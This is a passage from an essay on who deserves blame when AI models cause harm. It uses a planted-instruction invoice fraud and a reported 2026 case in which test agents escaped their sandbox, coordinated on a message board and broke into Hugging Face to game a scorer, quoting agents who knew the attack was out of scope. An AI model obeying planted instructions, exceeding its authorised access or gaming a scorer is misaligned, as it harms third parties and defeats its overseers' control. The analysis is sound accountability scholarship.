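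Blame is not a fixed quantity that wrongdoers divide among themselves. When two people plan and carry out a murder together, sharing the crime does not halve each person's guilt. People may think of blame as fixed because compensation often is. If the woman's treatment costs £10,000 and the theatre's owner pays £6,000, only £4,000 remains for anyone else to pay.

In these cases, each further party deserves blame only if it meets the control and knowledge conditions through its own conduct, including any careless failure to act. Excusing one party doesn't change how much blame the others deserve. A boss who orders an employee to do wrong may make the employee less culpable, but only by affecting what the employee knows or can safely refuse to do.

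In the invoice case, Firms A and B are in the same position as the theatre's owner. The model's exemption and C's disappearance are not enough reason to blame them, but they also cannot clear themselves just by blaming C.

### Where the human cases stop fitting models

Every human defendant in these cases already had their own character when someone put pressure on them. Penn did not create the desires that Kingston said the drug had released. A model's developer, by contrast, used training to give it whatever disposition the pressure works on. Sometimes the same company also creates the pressure, by writing the instructions, assigning the role or designing the task.

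Among the human cases, Ongwen's is the closest to a language model's, because the Lord's Resistance Army brought him up from the age of about nine. But his captors did not create his mind, and the judges relied on evidence that he could disobey Kony. Plum, in Pereboom's second thought experiment, is a better match because neuroscientists created and programmed him, then left him alone, but no court has tried anyone like him.

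This means the developer could also be to blame for making the model the way it is, but not that it is guilty whenever the model misbehaves. C, however, fits the human cases well because, like most people who deceive a clerk, he had no part in shaping the victim's employee.

The test for duress also relies on a comparison that works better for people than for AI models. Under the American Law Institute's version, jurors consider whether "a person of reasonable firmness" could have resisted the threat. They can judge this because they know roughly how firm people are, and neither the defendant nor the person making the threat decided how firm people would be. We can compare one model with other well-made models, but developers strongly influenced how easily all of them give in. If every developer released models that obeyed any stranger's instructions, such obedience would be normal, but that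 would not excuse the developers.

Duress is also an awkward comparison because the stakes seem to differ. We excuse the parent who steals because it is too much to ask anyone to let a criminal maim their child. A threatening prompt may change what a model does, but as far as we know the model has nothing comparable to lose. So C's trick is more like the lie about the parcel than the threat to the child.

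People can also lose an excuse because of an earlier choice. Under the American code, people cannot plead duress if they recklessly got into a situation where somebody was likely to coerce them. This is a form of tracing, and we cannot apply it to a model that had no say in where it would work. If Firm B recklessly let the model pay strangers' invoices without checks, we would blame the firm for its own recklessness, not because the model had lost an excuse.

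In law, innocent agency covers only the use of a person, and a model is not a person. This does not excuse C, because someone who trains a dog to steal is still a thief. The doctrine is harder to apply when an AI agent directs people who do not know what they are helping with.

Few of the pressures on a model are natural events like lightning, because people wrote most of what a model reads. But the writer may still be blameless. Suppose a supplier sent Firm B an honest email asking it to send all future payments to a new account. The supplier later closed that account and told Firm B, but the model finds only the old email in the firm's files and sends a payment to the closed account. The supplier's email caused the mistake, but the supplier did nothing wrong. Whether anyone at Firm B did something wrong depends on how carefully the firm kept its files and what it knew about how the model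 used them.

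## Are the people who trained the model culpable?

Nobody at Firm A wrote the instruction that C planted in the invoice or could have said which invoice would fool the model. Matthias would see that as a reason to clear the firm, but we often blame people for harms they could not have predicted in detail. A café owner who leaves a wet floor unmarked is to blame if someone slips and breaks a wrist, even though she did not know who would slip or when.

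### Foreseeing a kind of act

Suppose Firm A's tests show that the model obeys a planted instruction once in every 10,000 documents it reads, and Firm B gives it 50,000 documents a month. We should then expect five failures a month. If each document carries the same independent chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure in a month is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^50,000 ≈ 99.3%

Firm A's best prediction for any single document is that the model will behave properly, and it will be right 9,999 times out of 10,000. But the firm can be almost certain that the model will follow a planted instruction before the end of the month.

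Real failures would probably not be independent, because a criminal who finds wording that works will use it again. If failures came in batches of 50, Firm B would still suffer five a month on average, but the chance of any failure would be only about 10% in a given month and about 70% over a year. So Firm A could go months without a complaint and wrongly conclude that the problem had gone away.

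Philosophers disagree about how specific a wrongdoer's foresight has to be, as in the case of John and the treadmill. If Firm A had to foresee C's exact words, it could never be to blame, and neither could the café owner. The standard can also be too loose. Every carmaker knows that somebody will die in one of its cars, and that alone doesn't make it culpable. A reasonable middle position is that the firm must foresee a kind of failure narrow enough to suggest a precaution. For example, foreseeing that the model will sometimes obey instructions in the documents it reads suggests checking payments to new accounts, whereas foreseeing only that it will sometimes do harm suggests no particular precaution.

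Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, published on OpenAI's research blog, writes that "unknown unknowns" inevitably appear once people use a model widely. A developer can therefore foresee that new failures will occur, but not which ones. That general foresight gives the developer a duty to look for new failures, but it is not enough to make the developer culpable for each one that turns up. Sheahan describes a way of finding them from how users respond.

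Firm A might not know the failure rate. If it tested the model on 1,000 documents, it would have about a 90% chance of seeing no failures. It would need to test about 30,000 documents to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Firm B processes that many in under three weeks, so Firm A could not reasonably object that the test was too big. Making the test documents resemble the ones that criminals will send would be harder.

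### Blame for an earlier choice

When the model pays the fraudster, nobody at Firm A is watching or could stop it. To blame the firm's staff, we have to trace the payment back to something they did control, as we trace a drunk driver's crash back to the choice to drink. The staff chose what to reward in training, how much to test, whether to sell the model for paying invoices and what to tell Firm B about it.

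Tracing blame back to an earlier choice works only if that choice was a fault. A woman who teaches her nephew to drive makes it possible for him to run somebody over, but she has done nothing wrong. Similarly, training a model to follow written instructions is not a fault, since this ability makes it useful. Selling the model as a tool for paying invoices after testing it on only 1,000 documents might be a fault.

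The fault could be negligence or recklessness, depending on whether the developer knew about the risk. A developer that measures a failure and sells the model anyway cannot plead ignorance. If the risk was unjustifiable, the developer was reckless, which is usually worse than being negligent. Testing can still protect a developer from blame, because a developer that knows the failure rate can warn its customers or limit what the model does. If it does enough, it is not at fault. A developer that avoids testing so that it won't find out is in the same position as John, who threw away the booklet unread.

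### When training cannot remove the failure

Even if nobody knows how to train a model that never obeys planted instructions, Firm A is not excused by having done everything anyone could have done. That would be a good excuse if the firm had been forced to sell the model, but it chose to. Similarly, we would not excuse a carmaker for fitting family cars with brakes that fail once in 10,000 uses, even if nobody could build better ones.

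A developer can also take care outside of training. A check that stopped nine out of ten bad payments would reduce Firm B's failures from five a month to one every two months. A second check that caught nine out of ten of the rest would reduce them to one every twenty months, provided it did not tend to miss the same payments as the first. The same text would probably fool a second copy of the model, but it would not affect a phone call to the supplier.

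So the lack of a cure does not excuse Firm A, but it affects what due care requires. The firm should find out how often the model fails, tell its customers, build in whatever checks it can and refuse to sell the model for jobs where even a rare failure would be intolerable. If it did all this and C still got through, Firm A might owe compensation, but it would be hard to say that anyone there deserved blame.

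### Parents and dog breeders

Sparrow compared the programmers of a learning machine with parents, whom we don't blame for what their children do after leaving home. We excuse parents mainly because a grown child is a person who can take the blame himself, and also because they have no right to keep him at home. Neither reason applies to an exempt model, which can't take the blame and which Firm A may keep off the market for as long as it likes. Unlike parents, Firm A can also train many versions and keep the one that scores best.

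Parents can be partly to blame for what their adult children do. If a father knows that his son becomes violent when drunk, and recommends him to the neighbours as a babysitter without mentioning it, the father is partly to blame if the son gets drunk and hurts a child. A developer that sells a model for a particular job is likewise recommending it for that job, so it shares the blame for harm caused by a flaw it knew about and didn't disclose.

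A dog breeder is a better comparison for the people who trained the model. He selects for a trait such as tenacity over many generations, without deciding what any particular dog will do. If the resulting breed won't let go of a child's arm, whether he is to blame depends on what he knew, what he should have checked and what he told buyers. Even a careful breeder might not foresee the first such bite, but after several he should expect more.

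### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. OpenAI had trained the models, was running them and had written their instructions, so it was the developer, the deployer and the prompter, and there was no outsider like C.

The test, called ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. Each gives the model a piece of software with a known flaw, which the model must turn into a working attack. It proves that the attack works by retrieving a secret string called a flag. OpenAI (2026), in its first statement on 21 July, said that the test prompts models to attempt advanced attacks, so OpenAI had asked for hacking, but not for an attack on Hugging Face. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that the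 instructions clearly limited each agent to one specified flaw in its own target. The three work for METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, and OpenAI gave them access to its records over six days.

OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access. It had switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous hacking. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the test also ran without the standing instructions and automatic reviewer that protect its customers, and without the monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works.

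Switching off the classifiers made sense, since a model that refuses to hack cannot show how well it hacks. This is a much weaker reason for leaving out the monitors, because a monitor that only alerts staff doesn't stop a model from showing what it can do.

From 8 July, agents found ways to reach the internet and leave each other messages. Wijk and colleagues count about 1,200 agents on the main message board, which together posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and estimate that about 700 joined the attack. Most were copies of a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. Between 11 and 13 July, according to OpenAI's technical report, agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers, obtained credentials and downloaded four private code repositories.

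Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's account of thousands of individual actions over a weekend and its statement that it had told law enforcement. The known damage was limited, and *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the company found no evidence of changes to its public models.

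The agents were trying to cheat. Many had tasks that could not be solved using the specified flaw. They soon worked out how to calculate the flags without solving the tasks, but they assumed that an automatic scorer would read their transcripts and reject flags obtained this way. They attacked Hugging Face largely to find out how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer did not check the transcripts, so they could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

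### What the agents wrote

The agents stated many times in their recorded reasoning that the attack was out of bounds. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another noted that the attack was outside the intended scope and went on, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Wijk and colleagues found no agent that concluded hacking Hugging Face was part of the task.

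A few agents refused. One called the attack "clearly unethical" and said, "We won't." When an agent suggested emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, another vetoed the idea as a manipulative approach to a real person, and the first agent dropped it. But such objections rarely changed what the agents did, and agents rarely considered alerting a human.

This evidence has weaknesses. The search for signs that agents knew the attack was unintended covered only 10 to 30 transcripts. To review the many records, Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, and they warn that its account may be too charitable. A model's written reasoning may also be an incomplete guide to what produced its behaviour, although the quoted statements are clear enough.

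Those notes would have been damning if a human security tester had written them, because an impossible assignment and misbehaving colleagues do not excuse knowingly breaking into another company. By the test applied earlier to the clerk, these agents were therefore exempt rather than excused. If the agents are not fit for blame, their notes do not make them culpable. But the notes do show that the instructions were clear enough, and that anyone reading them as they were written would have known something was wrong.

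One exchange closely resembles the invoice case. An agent wrote that it should not harm real systems without authorisation, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline. The first agent's reasoning continued, "Wow crucial: GO authorization arrived!" Like Firm B's model, it had accepted an order from someone with no authority to give one. Here the order came from another model, but OpenAI had launched both.

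### What OpenAI knew beforehand

OpenAI had known for years that models find unintended ways to earn reward, which researchers call reward hacking. About a decade ago it described an agent in a boat-racing game that kept circling to hit the same targets and never finished the race. OpenAI's technical report says that reward hacking is present in all current frontier models.

OpenAI also knew that its models were becoming good at hacking. OECD's *OpenAI Warns of High Cybersecurity Risks from Next-Gen AI Models* (2025) records the company's warning in December 2025. The ExploitGym paper of May 2026, which Willison quotes, found that GPT-5.5 had completed 120 of the test's tasks. OpenAI had given feedback on the test and helped to run it.

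The impossible tasks were also partly foreseeable. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the targets cannot be attacked through the specified flaw. Before the breach, there were 198 tasks, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had ever solved, although the company says it noticed the importance of this only when it investigated.

Then there were the warnings inside the company, which the technical report lists.

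| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The news did not reach the leaders who handled the July incident |
| 27 June | An alert that they traced to agents taking ExploitGym | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | Agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal service | Took the service offline and closed the routes they had found |
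| 7 July | No new alert | Restarted the hacking tests |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual activity inside OpenAI | Began stopping the tests, and connected them to Hugging Face the next day |

Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, add that OpenAI did not shut down the research models until 23 July and found one still running on 29 July. They also associate the 1,200 agents and 70,000 messages with the June alert, but Wijk and colleagues give those figures for 8 to 13 July, so the June responders were not looking at anything on that scale.

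### Was it an accident?

OpenAI's technical report attributes the agents' behaviour to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, models that kept working for a long time, and messages that drew other models away from their goals. Joshua Saxe, a security specialist, told Stokel-Walker that this kind of testing was normal and that the industry had done it for years. The agents also relied on previously unknown software flaws, and nobody at OpenAI wanted them to attack another company.

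These three things were related, which made them more likely to happen together. If they had been unrelated and each had a one-in-a-hundred chance, the chance of all three would have been one in a million. But an agent with an impossible task will keep working if it has the budget, and the longer it works, the more likely it is to look for a way out and find the other agents. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. OpenAI also chose the budgets, some of which were far larger than its customers can use.

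The invoice calculation applies here too. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. Suppose there were 20,000 and that 22% of them, or 4,400, had one of the unsolved tasks. If only one in 1,000 of those looked for a forbidden way out, that would be about four or five agents. The one-in-1,000 rate is invented, but it shows that even a small chance of misbehaviour per agent can produce several cases. A single agent that succeeded could also tell the others.

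No one could have predicted that the agents would pick Hugging Face or how they would get in. But by July, it was foreseeable that agents given impossible tasks would try to cheat, and would attack the systems around them to do it, because they had already done so. This kind of failure is also specific enough to suggest precautions, such as removing the impossible tasks or letting agents give up.

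### Did the agents do what OpenAI asked?

The cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward told Stokel-Walker, "It was asked to do something, and it did it." If he were right, OpenAI would be like someone who orders a burglary. But Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, replied in the same article that hacking another company was "definitely on the list of not okay". The instructions that Wijk and colleagues describe support Hobbhahn's view.

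However, OpenAI rewarded behaviour it had not asked for. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a high reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI found that this sort of probing became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. Agents also learned in training to contact one another through improvised channels, probably because OpenAI had trained them to cooperate on other tasks.

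A company that forbids its salespeople to lie but pays them bonuses for sales they make by lying is partly to blame for the lies if it knows or should know about them. OpenAI says it discovered the pattern only afterwards, using monitors it had improved with hindsight. It also says that a good agent should sometimes find a shortcut, so it is hard to decide what to reward. Both points seem fair, and they make it difficult to blame the people who designed the rewards for every bad behavior the model learned. They do less to excuse anyone who saw the model misbehaving and let the tests continue.

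### Was OpenAI negligent?

Several outside observers think OpenAI was careless. Woodward called it "probably slightly reckless in some ways" to let the agents get so far. Stephen Casper of Harvard thought the test was neither well isolated nor well monitored. In *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, Sabin (2026) reported that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. Saxe thought OpenAI should probably have cut the test off from the outside world completely, though he admitted he did not know the details of its setup.

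OpenAI comes close to agreeing. Its 26 August blog post said that, with hindsight, some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", but its technical report from the same day said that they "could have". The difference matters because people are not at fault for everything they could have done but didn't.

We have to judge the staff by what they knew at the time. In May, one agent using a message board may have looked like a curiosity. In June, the activity that responders traced was inside OpenAI's own research environment. The restart on 7 July is harder to defend, because by then OpenAI knew that agents taking this test had seized control of one of its internal services. It sensibly closed the routes they had used, but it ran the test again with the same kind of agents, many of the same impossible tasks and no one reading their reasoning. It should also have asked why the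 agents kept trying to get out.

OpenAI could have taken precautions that did not depend on better training. It was already monitoring the reasoning of models in many of its training runs and in most of its internal coding work. It says that the monitoring system it had in August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The system it had in July might not have done as well, since the company improved it between those months. OpenAI also found that the agents' tendency to attack systems outside their task could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's usual software and standing instructions. Monitoring would not have spoiled a test of maximum ability, though using that software and those instructions might have.

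OpenAI has since made such monitoring compulsory for tests of its more capable models when they use tools. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company is also rewriting its main safety document. Improving a precaution after an accident doesn't prove that the old one was negligent, and treating it as proof would discourage improvements. It does suggest that the new precaution was feasible.

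On the public evidence, OpenAI's conduct as an organisation seems best described as negligent. If the people who approved the restart knew about the message board and the earlier trips onto the internet, their conduct could fairly be called reckless. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for the July response did not understand how significant the message board was. This makes it harder to blame any one of them, which is a problem of many hands inside a single company. Most of the evidence comes from OpenAI, and the agreed scope of Wijk and colleagues' investigation excluded the safeguards and the company's response.

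If OpenAI's staff were negligent, they would still be less culpable than a human who knowingly broke into Hugging Face. They would deserve blame for carelessly exposing other companies to an intrusion, not for deliberately committing one. This difference is the partial gap described earlier, and it would remain even if everyone agreed on exactly who had been careless.

### Hiding behind unpredictability

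Nguyen and colleagues object to the words "rogue", "autonomous" and "misaligned". They argue that investigators who start by asking why the model behaved as it did will end up making the company's defence for it, because the breach will look like a strange new event that no one could have anticipated. Nguyen and colleagues would start with management's decisions instead. They also consider it significant that OpenAI fired three researchers who had warned about its internal processes, although the firings alone do not show that the company was avoiding blame for the breach.

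OpenAI has used language of this kind. Its August post describes "dangerous actions that no human directed", and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* refers to outcomes that developers may not have anticipated. Both statements can be true without clearing anyone of blame, just as a kennel owner can be to blame when a dog bites someone without being told to.

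Nguyen and colleagues go too far in the other direction when they say that a model's outputs are simply the result of human processes and decisions. A bridge that falls down in a once-in-300-years storm is also the result of human decisions, but its builders may not be culpable. To show that somebody is culpable, we need to know which decision was at fault, and their list of dates is better evidence of this than their objection to the vocabulary. Asking why the model misbehaved can also help establish fault. We know that OpenAI's training rewarded cheating only because somebody investigated the model's behaviour.

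OpenAI published its agents' most incriminating remarks and invited outsiders to read them, which a company that wanted only to hide probably would not have done. But it has not always been so open. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes about 17,000 posts that researchers found on a long-dormant German wiki. OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had written to outside websites and that it had not disclosed the episode. It explained in a statement, reproduced in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, that it had historically treated misalignment "largely as a research question". This plausibly explains how staff could watch agents misbehave without treating it as an emergency, but it is a weak excuse, because a company that studies a failure has more reason than most to expect it.

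*OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026) reports that by late September OpenAI had notified dozens of outside parties about its agents' activities and was continuing its review. OpenAI said the Hugging Face breach was the most severe case it had found. Whether computer-crime law covers these activities is a separate question from whether anyone was careless.

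### Other developers' agents

Developers other than OpenAI have this problem too. The Decoder reports, citing METR, that Anthropic had disclosed similar cases in which agents escaped from test environments to cheat on tasks, and that METR had documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. Constellation Research lists coverage reporting that Anthropic admitted its Claude models had hacked three companies, and that Britain's AI Security Institute found 19 attempted attacks by Anthropic and OpenAI models.

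These cases could help OpenAI's defence a little, since they suggest that other competent developers had not solved the problem either. They do not show that OpenAI took due care, because a whole industry can be careless. They also count against any developer that runs such a test from now on. Before July 2026, that developer might have said that it had never heard of test agents breaking into another company to cheat, but now it would have to explain what it did to prevent such break-ins.

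## Are those who deployed or prompted the model culpable?

In the Hugging Face breach, one company trained the models, ran them and wrote their instructions. More often, different parties do these things, as in the invoice case. Neither Firm B nor C helped train the model, but the money would not have been misdirected if Firm B had denied the model access to its bank account or if C had written nothing.

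### What a deployer controls

Firm B cannot see how Firm A trained the model, and it would learn little from the weights even if Firm A handed them over. But Firm B decides which files the model reads, whether the model can send email or move money, and which actions need a person's approval. It can also switch the model off.

Some of these controls work even if nobody understands the model. If Firm B's bank won't let the model send more than £5,000 a day to accounts it has not paid before, Firm B can lose at most that much a day to new accounts, whatever C writes. So not being able to inspect the model is a poor excuse for giving it unlimited access, and is a reason to restrict that access.

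Firm B does depend on Firm A for some facts. Suppose Firm A said that the model obeyed a planted instruction in one of every million documents, when its tests had shown a rate of one in 10,000. Firm B would expect one failure every 20 months instead of five a month. If it chose weak checks for that reason, it would have at least a partial excuse, and Firm A would be to blame for misleading it.

Developers' contracts often make the user responsible for checking what a model produces. Farrag and Saber (2026), in *Where Accountability Lives*, compared the documentation of four AI coding tools with the legal terms of seven providers. Cursor's terms make users responsible for evaluating its suggestions, while its documentation describes a product that evaluates changes itself and records the result as an approval. A user who relied on that approval as the vendor described it might have a good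 excuse, despite the contract.

### Air Canada's chatbot

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot answered that customers who had already travelled could apply for the lower fare within 90 days of buying the ticket. Its answer linked to a page on which the airline ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied in time. The airline refused the refund, although an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

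In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), heard by British Columbia's small-claims body, the Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, said that this in effect treated the chatbot as "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called it "a remarkable submission". *AI and Liability* (2026), by the security expert Bruce Schneier, attributes the "separate legal entity" phrase to the airline, but it was Rivers's summary of an argument that the airline never explained.

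Rivers held that the chatbot was just part of the website, and that Air Canada was responsible for everything on it. He awarded Moffatt C$812.02, of which C$650.88 was damages and the rest was interest and fees.

The claim was for negligent misrepresentation, so Moffatt had to show that the airline had been careless. This brings the decision close to a finding of culpability, but there was little evidence of carelessness. Air Canada did not say what kind of chatbot it was, and Rivers did not identify anything that a particular employee should have done differently. He mostly explained why customers should not have to check one part of a website against another. An airline that could prove it had tested its chatbot thoroughly might have had a stronger defence.

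Moffatt asked the chatbot an ordinary question and did not try to trick it, so this was not context-driven misconduct. A customer who had manipulated the chatbot into offering a refund would have found it much harder to show that they had reasonably relied on its answer.

### Google's summaries

On 28 May 2026, a regional court in Munich held Google liable for false statements in its AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that appear with its search results (LG München I, 2026). Two related publishers had sued. When someone searched for one publisher's name with the German word for a scam, the summary began with "Yes" and described the publisher as known for dubious business practices. The AI had connected the publishers with unrelated firms. None of the linked pages made that connection, and the first article listed did not mention the publishers.

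German courts normally hold a search engine liable for linked content only after someone has notified it of an obvious violation, as Vetrugno (2026) explains in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*. The Munich court refused Google this protection because the AI summary was a new statement in its own words. Google had introduced the AI, and only Google could influence its algorithms. The court added that victims would otherwise have a gap in their protection, since they could not sue the owners of the linked pages for a statement those owners had never made.

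Google replied that users know they should not trust AI answers blindly and can follow the links. The court answered that people are usually liable for a false statement even if readers could have looked up the truth. It added that the summaries would be much less useful if readers had to check all the links.

The court ordered Google not to repeat most of the claims or face a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. The order was interim, and So (2026) reported in *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* that Google was set to appeal. Not every summary will count as Google's own statement. SKW Schwarz's *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026) describes a Berlin judgment of 1 June about summaries that pointed shoppers to cheap imitations of branded perfumes. The Berlin court held that Google had not used the brands' trademarks as its own, partly because the summaries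 kept to the content of the linked results.

The liability the Munich court applied does not require fault. According to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*, the court also gave less weight to Google's freedom of expression because an algorithm produced the opinion and no person held it. A journalist who wrote the same accusation might have been lying or careless, but quite possibly no one at Google had read the words before the public did.

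Google's conduct after the publishers complained looks worse. Their lawyer emailed Google a complaint on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process the email, so they sent the complaint again through its online form. A search on 10 February still produced a similar summary, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. The court said Google could have compared the summary with the pages it cited, but had not done so even after the complaint. Ignorance is a reasonable excuse for the first false summary, but a weaker one for those that appeared after the complaint.

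Schneier argues that a company would be liable for false summaries by human writers, so it should be liable for those by its AI. He adds that tests found mistakes in about 10% of Google's AI Overviews, which at five trillion searches a year would make 16,000 wrong summaries a second. The real number must be lower, because not every search produces a summary. But even 1% of 16,000 would be 160 a second, and Google could foresee that some of these would defame somebody.

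Schneier's comparison supports liability better than culpability. When an employee writes something defamatory, the employer may have to pay, but the employee may be the one to blame. If the writer is an exempt model, the employer still pays, but we cannot assume that anyone is to blame.

Google both developed and deployed its summaries. Firm B only deployed the model and has no influence on its algorithms, so that part of the Munich reasoning does not apply to it. Moffatt's case is closer to Firm B's, because Rivers held the airline responsible for what was on its website without asking who had built the chatbot.

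### The person who clicks "approve"

Suppose Firm B requires a clerk to approve every payment the model proposes. The clerk has 600 payments to approve in a seven-hour day, or 42 seconds for each. The screen shows the supplier's name and the amount, but not the invoice. The clerk approves the payment to the fraudster, and Firm B's managers say that a person checked it.

The researcher Madeleine Elish calls this kind of situation a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, as Farrag and Saber summarise it, the nearest human operator absorbs the responsibility for a failure they had only limited control over.

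A moral crumple zone can hide a responsibility gap. Even if nobody deserves blame, people may want a culprit and blame the clerk, whose name is on the approval. That would not close the gap, because the clerk had no fair chance to notice the fraud. Blaming the clerk can also protect people who are culpable, such as managers who set a quota of 600 invoices knowing that nobody could check that many.

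This doesn't excuse everyone who approves what a machine proposes. A clerk who had only ten payments a day to check, could see the whole invoice for each, and approved one without reading the invoice would be careless. We need to know how much time and information the person had, and whether they could refuse without getting into trouble.

Records may not show whether someone reviewed a model's work carefully. Farrag and Saber note that an approval in a software project proves that someone with authority clicked a button, but not that they understood the change. They cite a study at Microsoft in which only 14% of 570 code review comments concerned defects. Of the four AI coding tools they examined, two require a person to act before new code joins the main program. One vendor describes an agent that can approve changes below a chosen risk level, and one tool only advises a check. In the documentation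 they collected, they found no record that would show whether users had carried out the checks required by the terms. They studied documents rather than actual disputes, but even a careful reviewer could have trouble proving that they had checked the code.

### What the prompter wanted

Users who prompt a model differ in what they know and intend. They may manipulate it on purpose, use it carelessly, or write to it in distress.

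A user who deliberately manipulates a model controls what he writes and usually knows what he is trying to get, but his culpability also depends on his purpose. Chris Bakke exposed a weakness when he got a car dealership's chatbot to agree to sell him a car for $1. Someone who used the same trick to get a refund he wasn't owed would be cheating, while a tester the dealership had hired to try it would be doing her job.

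Not knowing whose model will read the planted text does not excuse an outsider such as C, just as a man who scatters nails on a road is to blame for the punctures even if he doesn't know whose tyres he will ruin. But an outsider might not be to blame for all the resulting harm. Suppose a job applicant hides a line in her CV telling any AI that reads it to rank her first, and the model responds by deleting the other applications. She is to blame for trying to cheat, but unless she had reason to expect the deletions, she is no more to blame for them than the friend who drugged Walsh's drink as a prank would be for the stabbing.

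Whether a user was careless depends on what they could be expected to know. The programmer who told a model to make the tests pass, and checked only whether they passed, was careless if he had seen models rewrite tests before. Someone using such a tool for the first time may have had no reason to suspect that it would do this. Developers and deployers usually know much more about these failures than users do, so we should expect more of them.

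A user in distress may be the person harmed. He may not be thinking about how his words will affect the model's answers, and Strawson's plea "He wasn't himself" may fit him better than any model. His condition does not excuse the developer or deployer, who can expect some of their very many users to be in distress at any time.

### When someone lies to the model

Suppose a man tells a chatbot he has forgotten his laptop password, then uses its advice to get into his ex-wife's laptop. Unlike a locksmith, who could ask him for proof of ownership, a chatbot usually has to decide based on what he types.

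Under Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026 and used in training, Claude is supposed to consider everyone who might plausibly send a given message and choose the response that would be best for that whole group. If 990 out of 1,000 people who ask about a forgotten password are honest, and the other ten could find the same advice elsewhere, it is probably right to help. But some requests are so dangerous that Claude should refuse even if only one sender in a million would misuse the answer.

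The constitution also holds what Claude does unprompted to a higher standard than what it does on instructions. It gives the analogy of a financial adviser, who is more culpable for moving a client's money into bad investments on his own initiative than on the client's instructions. According to the constitution, businesses that build on Claude take on responsibility for appropriate use on their platforms by accepting Anthropic's usage policies.

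OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, similarly tells them to assume good intentions unless there is reason not to. Both documents say a model should treat instructions inside a document or email as information, not orders. A model that followed this rule would not have obeyed C.

These rules seem sensible, and the man who lied about the laptop is to blame for the break-in. But a developer that decides how to treat 1,000 similar messages knows that some of the senders are lying, and it accepts a risk on behalf of people like the ex-wife. The man's lie excuses the developer if that risk was reasonable, but otherwise the developer is culpable too.

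A published rule can also count against the developer. If Firm A had published a rule against obeying instructions in documents, it could hardly say later that it had never thought of the problem. Relying on that rule would only partly excuse Firm B, because publishing a rule doesn't guarantee that the model will follow it.

### *Raine v. OpenAI*

Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT. His family sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman.

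OpenAI responded in a court filing on 25 November 2025 that, to the extent anything caused Adam Raine's death, potential causes include "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT" (quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine’s ChatGPT Rule Violations*). According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), OpenAI said that the chatbot had directed Adam more than 100 times to seek help. It also said that Adam had told ChatGPT he had had suicidal thoughts for several years before he first used it, and that a full reading of his chats showed that ChatGPT did not cause his death.

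The family's complaint calls the death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices". Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reports that the family alleges OpenAI's monitoring system flagged more than 200 mentions of suicide by Adam, while ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times. The complaint says the chatbot went on to discuss methods and validate his plans. *ChatGPT firm blames boy’s suicide on ‘misuse’ of its technology* (Booth, 2025) quotes the family's lawyer, who spoke of "months of encouragement from ChatGPT".

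The two sides' totals don't contradict each other. A message that urges someone to call a helpline may also mention suicide, so both sides could have counted it. A chatbot could also recommend help 100 times and do serious harm in other messages. To judge what the chatbot did, a court would need to read its messages and know when it sent them.

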